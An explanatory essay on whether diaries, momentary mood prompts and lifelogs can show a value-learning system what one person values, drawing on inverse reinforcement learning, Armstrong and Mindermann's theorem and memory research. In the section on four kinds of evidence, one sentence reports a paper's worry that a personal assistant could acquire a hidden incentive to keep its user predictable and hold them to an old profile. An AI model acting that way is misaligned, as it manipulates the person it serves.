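# Can diaries and lifelogs show a learning system what a person values?

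## What would a system be learning, and from which records?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from evidence about them, so that an AI system can act on it. The evidence usually comes from many people, for example through surveys or choices between two machine-written answers. Personal records, by contrast, follow one person for months or years. They include diaries, answers to questions that an app sends at random moments, troubles typed into chatbots and, in a few cases, footage from a camera worn all day. How much they show about that person's values depends on what counts as a value and on how each record came to exist.

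Here, a value is something a person treats as important across many situations and would stand by on reflection. A preference is a ranking of one option over another in a particular choice. Someone who takes the train to Milan instead of the plane has a preference, and the value behind it might be thrift or the protection of nature. Identifying which one would help software book the person's next trip.

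### Software that acts in one person's name

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a September 2025 essay, imagines that everyone has a "personal advocate", an AI agent that bargains for its owner. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that neighbours could settle disputes over noise or smoke by private deals if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining rarely is cheap, so governments make blanket rules, but agents might change that. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route down a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent pays it or chooses another route. In smaller examples, an owner tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or will share a car if the detour adds less than ten minutes.

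Nobody could write out such terms in advance for every situation. The advocate would have to work out its owner's position on questions the owner has never considered, and it can't do that from a list of past choices unless it also knows what those choices were for. Krier expects the advocate to build its model of the owner through long conversation and continuous learning, and to update it as the owner changes. But Krier says "the hardest part" is designing such an advocate and showing that it is aligned to its owner.

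Daniel Sosebee's *Personal-Values Alignment Tech* (2026) takes up that gap. Sosebee calls the missing component a "values profile" and considers the problem largely unsolved. A developer could give the model the profile as text each time it acts, or train the model on data about the user's values. Either way, another system would have to keep the advocate up to date with its owner's values. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, also foresees agents that act as people's "faithful representatives".

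An agent could skip all this and act on what people in general want, the population baseline. This is a better guess than it sounds, because surveys in 82 countries have found that most societies rank the basic human values in much the same order on average. But the surveys also found large differences between individuals, and Krier's scheme depends on those differences. Agents that bargained from the average would quote the same price for fumes at every house on the street, whether or not anyone living there had asthma.

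Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measured how much knowing a person's values improves the advice a model gives. They collected value questionnaires from 959 US adults, picked 152 who were as unlike one another as possible, and used a language model to write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. For each dilemma, their system multiplies two numbers for every value: *u*, how far the person rates the value above or below their own average, and *r*, how relevant the value is to the dilemma (0, 0.5 or 1). It then instructs the model to favour the two values with the highest products. This advice matched the person's questionnaire better than advice based on age, gender, politics and ethnicity, and better than advice from a model that had the person's entire profile in its prompt. It therefore helps to know which values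 a situation involves as well as which values the person holds. Selecting such dissimilar people probably makes any individualised method look better. The researchers also judged the advice against the questionnaire and did not set out to predict what these people would choose.

A small real-world trial suggests how much an agent can do with a short record of a person's preferences. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about things they might buy or sell. Agents then traded on their behalf with no further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants reported broad satisfaction. One agent judged its owner's taste in snowboards correctly but, not knowing what the owner already had, bought the same one. Satisfaction was also a poor measure of how well the agents had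 done. In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, which got them worse prices, yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale).

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

The standard methods of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use people's preferences rather than looking for their values directly. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of model outputs. Developers fit a scoring program to those comparisons and then train the model to produce outputs that score highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying approach "preferentist" because it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values.

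Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference contains too little information. Mathematically, it is an ordering of two options. Whether it is read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgment with everything considered, it does not include the person's reason. Without the reason, it is hard to predict how the preference extends to new options in ways the person would endorse. They would instead model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as honesty or beauty, weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then decides. This process derives preferences from values. The weighing can fail. For example, a person who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may find neither option better, but not find them equal either.

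Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. They drew their sample from work citing four well-known papers, three or four of which concern learning from human feedback, so the 82% describes that line of research better than the whole field. The people reading the papers also disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a paper defined values. Even so, the percentages are high enough that the pattern would hold despite considerable error.

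The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, recommends speaking of preferences rather than values because "values" invites preconceptions about morality. Russell wants machines to predict which life each person on Earth would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain. But a preference between whole lives sounds much more like a considered judgment than like a click on one of two answers. If that is what Russell means, the disagreement is partly verbal. That still leaves the practical question of which evidence bears on a judgment about whole lives.

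Two proposals would limit how a system acts on what it learns. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, points out that even coherent preferences often do social damage, and proposes a fixed minimum standard that no preference may violate. Krier would bind the advocate by law and by its provider's terms.

### Four things a record might reveal

A personal record can provide evidence about how a moment felt, how the person remembers it, what the person chose, and what the person endorses on reflection. Reflective endorsement means agreeing with a value after informed and unhurried thought.

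In an invented case, an accountant named Ines writes in her diary every fortnight or so that she wants to paint. She also has an app that asks at random moments how she feels. Twice in the spring it prompts her while she is painting, and both times she reports more enjoyment than at any other prompt that week. A log of her evenings shows five hours of painting in three months and over a hundred of television. In June she writes that the spring's painting was frustrating, because she now judges all of it by one ruined portrait.

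A system that learned from her feelings in the moment would clear her calendar for painting. If it learned from her choices it would recommend another series, and if it learned from her memories it might tactfully drop the subject. None of this settles what she endorses. Shown the whole record on a quiet Sunday, Ines might say that painting matters a great deal to her and that she is too tired after work to start. Or she might say that she likes the thought of being someone who paints, and is content with her evenings as they are. Both answers fit every entry. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that conduct alone cannot decide between such explanations.)

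The same gap between what people choose and what they endorse appears outside hobbies. In a presidential column for the Association for Psychological Science, the columnist says they would rather write than scroll through bad news, but they find scrolling irresistible even though it brings only misery. The columnist then asks how a computer could work out what people want when they do not know themselves.

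Values, as defined above, are what a person endorses. Feelings, memories and choices are evidence about them, sometimes good evidence. Values can also change. People learn what they enjoy, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that they can change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art until they come to appreciate it. If Ines took a class, last year's log would be a bad guide to her current values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the more troubling possibility that a personal assistant acquires a hidden incentive to keep its user predictable, and so holds the person to an old profile.

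### Diaries, prompts and logs

What a record can show depends on its recording process: whatever decides which events and thoughts enter it, and in what form.

A person writes a diary after the events it describes, and decides nearly everything about it, including whether to write at all that day. The intended reader is usually the writer, sometimes a spouse or posterity. Diaries are therefore a good record of what the writer remembers and says they intend. What the writer chooses to record is also a clue to what they value, since people tend to write down what mattered to them that evening. But the clue is ambiguous, because a week without entries can mean that the writer was content or that they were ill.

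In experience sampling, a researcher or an app prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing, feeling or wanting at that moment. The researcher chooses the questions and the schedule, and collects the answers for their own use. The participant decides only whether and how to answer. Of the three kinds of record, this is the closest to how a moment felt, but it covers only what somebody thought to ask.

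A lifelog is a record that a device captures automatically and continuously, by camera, microphone, screen capture or sensors. The device's designer decides what it can pick up, and the wearer decides when to take it off. Otherwise, nobody selects what is recorded, and often nobody has a particular reader in mind. A lifelog is good evidence of what a person did and for how long, but it rarely shows why.

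People tried to record their whole lives before devices could do it automatically. Robert Shields, a minister and teacher in the state of Washington, chronicled his life at five-minute intervals from 1972 until a stroke stopped him in 1997. His record fills 91 boxes and contains 37.5 million words, about 4,100 a day and thirty times the length of Samuel Pepys's diary. It falls between a diary and a lifelog, because Shields wrote every word himself but on a fixed schedule. The engineer Steve Mann built wearable cameras for automatic capture in the 1980s and began to transmit his daily life continuously in 1994. Gordon Bell's MyLifeBits, a project of the early 2000s, aimed to store a whole lifetime digitally, with full-text search and annotations. The US defence research agency DARPA started a LifeLog programme in 2003 and cancelled it within about a year. Most people now carry much of the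 equipment in a smartphone. Bell's design suited a person who wanted to find things again, but inferring what that person cares about from the same files is a different task.

### The Schwartz values and their questionnaire

To check what a system has learned about someone, researchers need something to compare it with, and many use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and have an order of importance that characterises the individual. The original ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition are easy to pursue together and opposites such as power and universalism tend to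 conflict. A later version divides the circle into nineteen values, for example by separating care for nature from tolerance of people unlike oneself.

Schwartz claims that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, but do when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. If that is right, a faithful account of ordinary days may hardly mention the writer's values, and the pages about a hard decision should be more informative than their number suggests. Chat histories may be useful for the same reason. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in a quarter of the requests for personal advice.

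The Portrait Values Questionnaire gives people one-sentence descriptions of a person and asks how much that person is like them. Examples in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) include "It is important to her to have a good time", for hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", for conformity. The reasoning is that people can recognise their values in a portrait even if they have never put them into words. The current version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, and most people finish it in four to eight minutes. Researchers average the three ratings for each value and then usually subtract the person's average over all the items. Someone who averages 4.2 overall and 5.0 on the items for tradition scores +0.8 on tradition. The subtraction turns the ratings into priorities, which matter more than absolute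 levels when two values conflict.

A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer twice, and valid if it measures the right thing. If a man always describes himself as generous but isn't, his answers are reliable but not a valid measure of his generosity. Schwartz reports a narrower kind of reliability, called alpha, which reflects how well the items for one value agree with each other in a single sitting. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1. It averages 0.72 for the nineteen values, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84, but only 0.57 for the 21-item version in the European Social Survey, which measures the original ten.

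These numbers limit what any comparison with the questionnaire can show. By a standard psychometric formula, even perfect estimates of a person's true values would have an expected correlation of at most √*r* with a score of reliability *r*, or about 0.85 where *r* is 0.72 and 0.69 where it is 0.48. If a system's estimates from diaries don't agree perfectly with the questionnaire, the system may be misreading the diaries or the questionnaire may be noisy. Alpha also doesn't measure changes from one week to the next, so the real maximum correlation could be lower.

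The evidence for validity is mostly about groups. Schwartz reports that all nineteen values came out as distinct in 65% of 90 samples. He also reports that correlations with outside variables tend to follow the order of values around the circle. The correlation with religiosity, for example, is highest for tradition, lowest for hedonism, and declines steadily in between. These results are good support for the theory but much weaker support for the claim that one woman's self-direction score is right about her. She also fills in the questionnaire in a few minutes, which leaves little time for unhurried thought.

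A system can be tested on whether it agrees with a person's questionnaire answers, predicts what the person does, or agrees with the person's considered judgment. Ines's case shows how a system could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. *Beyond Recall* (2026) argues that claims of alignment with a specific individual become testable only once there is some measure of how accurately the system represents that individual. The meaning of such a claim depends on which measure is used. Considered judgment comes closest to what "value" means, but it is the most laborious to obtain because someone has to sit down with the person and ask. This is impossible with patients who can no longer answer, whose treatment choices some researchers hope to predict.

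## Can records identify a person's values without a theory of how the person errs?

To infer what Ines values from the hours in her evening log, a system needs a rule that connects what people do with what they care about. Any such rule includes a theory of how people err, even if the theory is only that they rarely do.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns to maximise its total score. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good plan. Economists separately developed much the same method, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest real-world application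 they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Most methods assume that people tend to choose what they value most but make random errors. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the action's long-run value to the person and *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always choosing the best. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies therefore equals *β* times the difference in value. If each of Ines's free hours counts as one choice, television beats painting by at least twenty to one (over a hundred hours against five). With *β* = 1, the system infers that an hour of television is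 worth about three units more to her than an hour of painting (ln 20 ≈ 3.0). It treats every evening when she was too tired to paint as evidence that she doesn't much want to.

Even if a person is rational, records of their choices don't fully determine what they value. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits the behaviour perfectly and is generally wrong. The error may not show until circumstances change, because reward functions that predict the same behaviour today can predict different behaviour in a new environment. Ines's log fits both a taste for television and a taste for whatever takes no effort after nine in the evening, but the two would predict different behaviour if she moved to a four-day week. Observing a person in varied circumstances therefore helps. Rawat and Rust cite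 a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the rewards up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the observer has the right model of how the person chooses.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including intelligence, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, *p*(*R*) = *π*, which describes what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer already knows *π* perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. The observer must then recover *p* and *R* from *π*.

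A person's policy *π* alone doesn't determine their values. Any reward function fits everything the person does if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs *π*.

Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

- **A rational agent.** The reward is 1 whenever Ines does what she in fact does and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. On this account she wants exactly the evenings she has.
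- **An anti-rational agent.** The reward has the opposite sign, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She hates her evenings and unfailingly chooses them.
- **An indifferent agent.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner simply outputs *π*. She wants nothing and acts from habit.

If some *p* and *R* describe Ines correctly, including her quirks, then −*R* fits her behaviour equally well when combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given. An assistant that acted on −*R* would work against everything she wants, and her behaviour would provide no evidence against −*R*.

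When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the simplest pair would be the right one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get *π* by running *p* on *R*, which takes very little extra code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than *π* itself.
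2. Given *π*, a few lines of code are enough to build the rational, anti-rational and indifferent agents above. These are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. The true pair has to contain information that *π* lacks, namely which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of what people pay doesn't mark any part of the price as an error. So the true pair is probably more complex than the three absurd ones, and a preference for simplicity would rank it below them.

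Armstrong and Mindermann prove everything except the claim that the true pair is more complex, which they call a conjecture and support with informal arguments. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct answer is a single character. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's goals from the opposite goals. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

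Nobody would seriously propose that Ines is trying to have evenings she hates, even though her evenings fit that explanation perfectly. An observer rejects it because of what they already believed about people.

### Ten diary entries

The problem also applies to diaries, even though a writer can simply name what she cares about, because writing is also behaviour and *π* covers it. In a diary, the recording process plays much of the planner's role, since it determines how the writer's values lead to what she writes. A person who values painting may, for example, fill pages with something else.

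Suppose a diary has ten entries, eight of them about work, and that before reading it we think the writer is equally likely to value her career most or painting most. Suppose also that people write about what matters to them, so that work appears in 80% of entries by someone who values career most and 30% of entries by someone who values painting most. The diary is then (0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)² ≈ 209 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and the probability that she values her career most rises from 0.5 to 209/210, or about 0.995. Different assumptions about how people choose what to record give different probabilities.

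| What people write about | Share of a careerist's entries about work | Share of a painter's entries about work | Probability that she values career most |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters to them | 80% | 30% | 0.995 |
| Whatever filled the day | the same | the same | 0.5 |
| What frustrates what they value | 30% | 80% | 0.005 |

The last row is plausible. A painter whose job takes up her evenings might well complain about the job eight times out of ten, while a careerist whose work is going well complains about her landlord. The calculation treats the entries as independent, so it gives too much weight to eight entries about one disastrous project. Still, the same ten pages can support near-certainty in either direction. Which row resembles real diarists is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what they leave out.

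A careful system might treat the recording process as uncertain, with a 70% chance that the writer records what matters to her and a 30% chance that she records what frustrates her. After the ten entries, its probability that she values her career is 0.70. That number comes from the system's initial guess about how she writes. A thousand entries in the same proportion would leave it at 0.70, because nearly all the probability would lie on two hypotheses that make each new entry equally likely. Either she values her career and writes about what she loves, or she values painting and writes about what gets in her way. This is a small and fairly realistic example of Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal.

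Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for someone who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each turns out. Imagine a café that is good on 40% of visits and a customer who registers half of the bad visits as good. To this customer, the café seems good 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. If the same distortion applies to every option, the customer chooses exactly as an unbiased person would in a town where the cafés really are as good as they seem to this customer. An observer who sees only the choices can never tell these two people apart. Checking the quality of the food would help, which is an argument for records that include outcomes as well as choices. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, describe a restricted version of the same obstacle for personal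 archives. They recommend labelling each statement as, for example, an observation, a feeling or an interpretation, so that a later summary can't present one as another.

### Writing down the mistakes

An observer who needs a theory of error can supply one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It starts with the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

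The program models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. With *k* = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the later sum feels like $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Only some people foresee such reversals and plan around them. The program calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise, and uses the results to assign each combination a probability.

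In one test, a simulated person goes out to eat three times in a small grid of streets. They choose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and their route to the café is a long detour that avoids passing a donut shop. Under a standard model, the person prefers donuts and the detour is noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, since someone who feared temptation would have a reason for the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) also inferred a preference for the café, which is too close to half to show that most people would agree. It is also unclear what agreement would prove, because nobody could ask the simulated person what they preferred. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human guesses as a priority.

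Work of this kind doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows how to infer preferences by making assumptions about how people err. The program models only people who tend to choose what they want, which rules out an anti-rational eater. It also counts the undiscounted value of each meal as the person's real preference, so the pull of a nearby donut is a mistake by assumption. That seems right for donuts. Applied to Ines, the model could treat television as the temptation and painting as her real preference. But if she only likes the idea of being someone who paints, her mistake is in planning to paint rather than in how she spends her evenings. The program doesn't include that possibility, and no data could favour it until it did. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) adds another kind of error by modelling people whose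 planning is limited. Its system can infer what someone was trying to do even when the plan fails.

The list of possible errors is long, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone can complete it. In the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, Christiano considers it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Better prediction doesn't help, since a machine that predicted Ines's evenings perfectly would only reproduce her television watching. To do better than she does, it would need a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and thinks that writing one down is probably no easier than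 writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

The objection is weaker for modest tasks. Christiano grants that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, and the Google Maps result supports this. An assistant can book the train Ines would have booked anyway without a model of her reasons. The problem gets harder the further the assistant departs from what she would have done, and Krier's personal advocate would depart from it often.

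A roughly correct model of how a person errs is not guaranteed to give roughly correct values, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they have almost nothing in common. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how strongly the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one. These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of human bias led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better theories of error are therefore worth having, though nobody can yet say how accurate they need to be.

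People also err because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person, for instance a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for the viewer but can't reliably learn how the others compare. To recover those comparisons, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume a specific pattern of error, in which the viewer follows the noisy choice formula above with estimates that converge on the truth. Knowing the best option can be enough for a film service, but an advocate that must weigh diesel smoke against money needs the comparisons.

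### Adding more kinds of evidence

A system could learn from many kinds of behaviour instead of modelling one kind better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that people constantly reveal what they want. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it continue, so whatever it was about to do was probably bad. A pristine carpet beside a worn path suggests that people have been careful not to step on it. Even a plain instruction such as "Do not go into the water" reveals more than its literal meaning, because a robot could comply by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said so.

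Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as approximately rational choices, using the same exponential formula as before. To interpret a new kind of behaviour, the observer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and a "grounding", which translates each option into something the person could want. If the pieces of evidence are independent given what the person wants, the observer multiplies their probabilities. The kind of behaviour the person chooses can also be evidence, since someone who hits the off switch has decided against a gentler correction.

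This is a useful way to think about a diary. Ines's options on a given evening include every entry she might write, as well as writing nothing. The grounding is much harder to specify. Jeon and colleagues mostly have in mind people who are trying to influence a robot, such as someone who tells it to avoid the rug because they want it to do so. Ines isn't instructing anyone, and complaining about work may bring her relief whatever she thinks of her career. Writing the complaint may therefore be a good choice even if the entry is a poor guide to the life she wants. Each row of the table above is a different grounding, and the formula works equally well with any of them.

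A second source can help if the observer understands how it arose. Suppose the system that gave a 70% chance to "writes about what matters" finds a record of free weekends that is four times as likely from a painter as from a careerist. Its probabilities for career and for "writes about what matters" both fall from 0.70 to about 0.37, so the record also changes how the system interprets the diary. But both changes depend on the figure of four, which is an assumption about how people who love painting spend their weekends. If that assumption is wrong in the same direction as the one about the diary, combining the sources makes the system more confident but no more accurate. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand. Christiano's thought experiment already includes every kind of behaviour, so adding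 sources alone doesn't meet the objection.

### Relying on what people assume about each other

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and didn't come from watching behaviour. The researchers call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small set of them into machines. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of them already.

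A person's reasoning might reveal their goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, and she calls his bet. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are opposites. If an observer could see that she reasoned only from the cards, the first explanation would be much more plausible. A diary can record such reasoning when a log of moves can't, which is probably the best argument for using written records rather than behavior alone. But this only works if her words mean what they seem to mean and she didn't invent the reasons afterwards.

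Shared assumptions easily rule out the anti-rational agent, but they help much less with ordinary disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about which answer to a betting puzzle was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If Ines's friends read her diary and log, they would all reject the idea that she is trying to be unhappy, but some would say she is exhausted and others that she doesn't really want to paint. Her assistant has to work out which of these explanations is right.

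Defining values by reflective endorsement partly answers Christiano. The complete table would include what Ines would say after a month's rest with all the facts before her, so an observer could look up her values without separating her wants from her errors. Someone would still have to decide which conditions count as proper reflection. That is another normative assumption, though Ines could perhaps help choose it. Her actual diary covers only a tiny part of the table, and she wrote little of it when so rested and informed.

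### Changing what happens

Biechy and colleagues find a way around their own result for confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad news about things they already believe to be good. If an observer can secretly make a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up, while a strongly biased one will carry on. With enough failures, the observer can tell the two apart at any chosen level of confidence. The method requires the person to be confident in the option at the start, and it can fail for the café customer's kind of bias, which doesn't depend on prior beliefs. They leave open whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. They also prove that a person with this bias has some chance of staying with an inferior option for ever, so a long, unbroken habit is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems.

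An assistant could ask Ines why she writes so much about work, though it shouldn't go as far as sabotaging her painting to see whether she persists. Her answer would also be behaviour to interpret, but the careerist and the painter who would have written the same ten entries would probably answer differently.

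## Do logs kept in the moment correct the errors of memory?

If an assistant asked Ines whether she enjoyed painting this spring, she would answer from memory, as she did in her diary, where she judged the whole season by one ruined portrait. Yet both times the app prompted her while she was painting, she reported more enjoyment than at any other prompt that week. Psychologists have compared these two kinds of report for over thirty years, and their results only partly support treating the answers given in the moment as the truth and the diary as a less accurate version.

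### The peak, the end and the missing hours

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed gradually to 15 °C, which was still painful but, for most people, distinctly less so. When later given a choice of which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the long one, even though it involved more pain in total.

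The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode largely by its most intense and last moments and give little weight to its length. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute, when the short trial ends, and then falls steadily to 5 over the next 30 seconds of the long trial. Total pain, added up second by second, is 480 for the short trial and 675 for the long one. The average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, which matches what people chose.

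But the plain average of all the moments also falls, from 8 to 7.5, so this experiment can't show that people rely on peaks and ends rather than on the average. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. Peaks and ends correlated with later judgments at 0.58, a large effect, but about the same as for the plain average. The length of the episode had essentially no effect, so the evidence is stronger that remembered ratings leave out duration than that they depend on peaks and ends in particular.

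The peak-end rule also holds outside the laboratory, with some qualifications. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people and found that peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later judged their well-being. This influence depended on how the researchers worded the later question and whether they defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week.

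A log can restore the missing time. If a system has a record of how many hours Ines spent on something and how she felt at a sample of moments, it can estimate her total enjoyment, which it can't get from her diary. That leaves open whether the total is what matters. In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher John Broome (1996) considers doctors who can sometimes make a painful procedure end more gently by prolonging it. The patient then suffers more pain but judges the whole episode less bad, and Broome asks whether the doctor should do it. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replies that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

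*Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) reports a trial in which doctors prolonged the procedure for half of 682 outpatients by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. A system that adds up the discomfort logged at each moment would count the extra time as a harm, while one that learns from patients' memories would count it as a benefit. Neither the logs nor the memories contain a reason to prefer one way of counting over the other.

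### How beliefs replace forgotten feelings

The psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore offered a broader account of these errors in 2002. People can report a feeling directly while it lasts, but they can't store it and retrieve it later. Soon afterwards, they can reconstruct it from details of the occasion. As the details fade, or when a question covers a long period, they fall back on general beliefs about the situation ("holidays are fun") or about themselves ("I'm a worrier"). On this account, an entry Ines writes the same evening is a different kind of evidence from her summary of the spring, even though both are in the same diary.

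General beliefs also shape what people expect and choose. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that people's expectations, choices and memories agree with each other, which makes it hard to learn from experience. For example, a man who believes he loves sailing may expect to enjoy it, pay for it every summer and remember enjoying it, although he spends most of each trip cold and bored. A system with access to his plans, bank statements and diary might treat them as three independent pieces of evidence that he enjoys sailing. If it multiplied their probabilities, as the method of Jeon and colleagues would allow for independent evidence, it would count one belief three times. The system would learn more about whether he enjoys sailing from a few prompts on the boat than from another ten years of diary entries.

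People can also mistake invented memories for their own. Craig Barclay and Henry Wellman (1986) had people keep diaries and later showed them genuine entries mixed with altered versions. The diarists recognised most of the genuine entries, but they also accepted many of the altered ones, more often as time passed. An altered entry can evidently feel familiar if it fits what usually happens to a person. Ines might therefore agree with a slightly wrong summary of her diary, so her agreement with a system's summary is weak evidence that it is accurate.

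A difference between a diary and a set of prompts isn't necessarily an error of memory. Researchers have often found that people rate their feelings over a period as more intense afterwards than the average of their reports during it. Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024), in *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, tested whether memory causes this gap. They asked 399 people to rate their feelings over periods of different lengths. People rated both good and bad feelings higher for the week as a whole than the average of their daily ratings. At the end of the week, they also rated each day again from memory. If memory exaggerated feelings, these ratings should have been higher than those they gave on the day, but they were lower.

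The gap therefore probably comes largely from how people sum up a longer period. Asking someone about their week is different from asking about each day, because a person describing a week may reasonably mention the row on Tuesday and skip the four hours of filing. Anvari and colleagues used an online convenience sample and caution that other groups and methods need testing. Still, when a system compares Ines's fortnightly diary entries with her answers to the prompts, the diary will probably show stronger feelings even if she has forgotten nothing.

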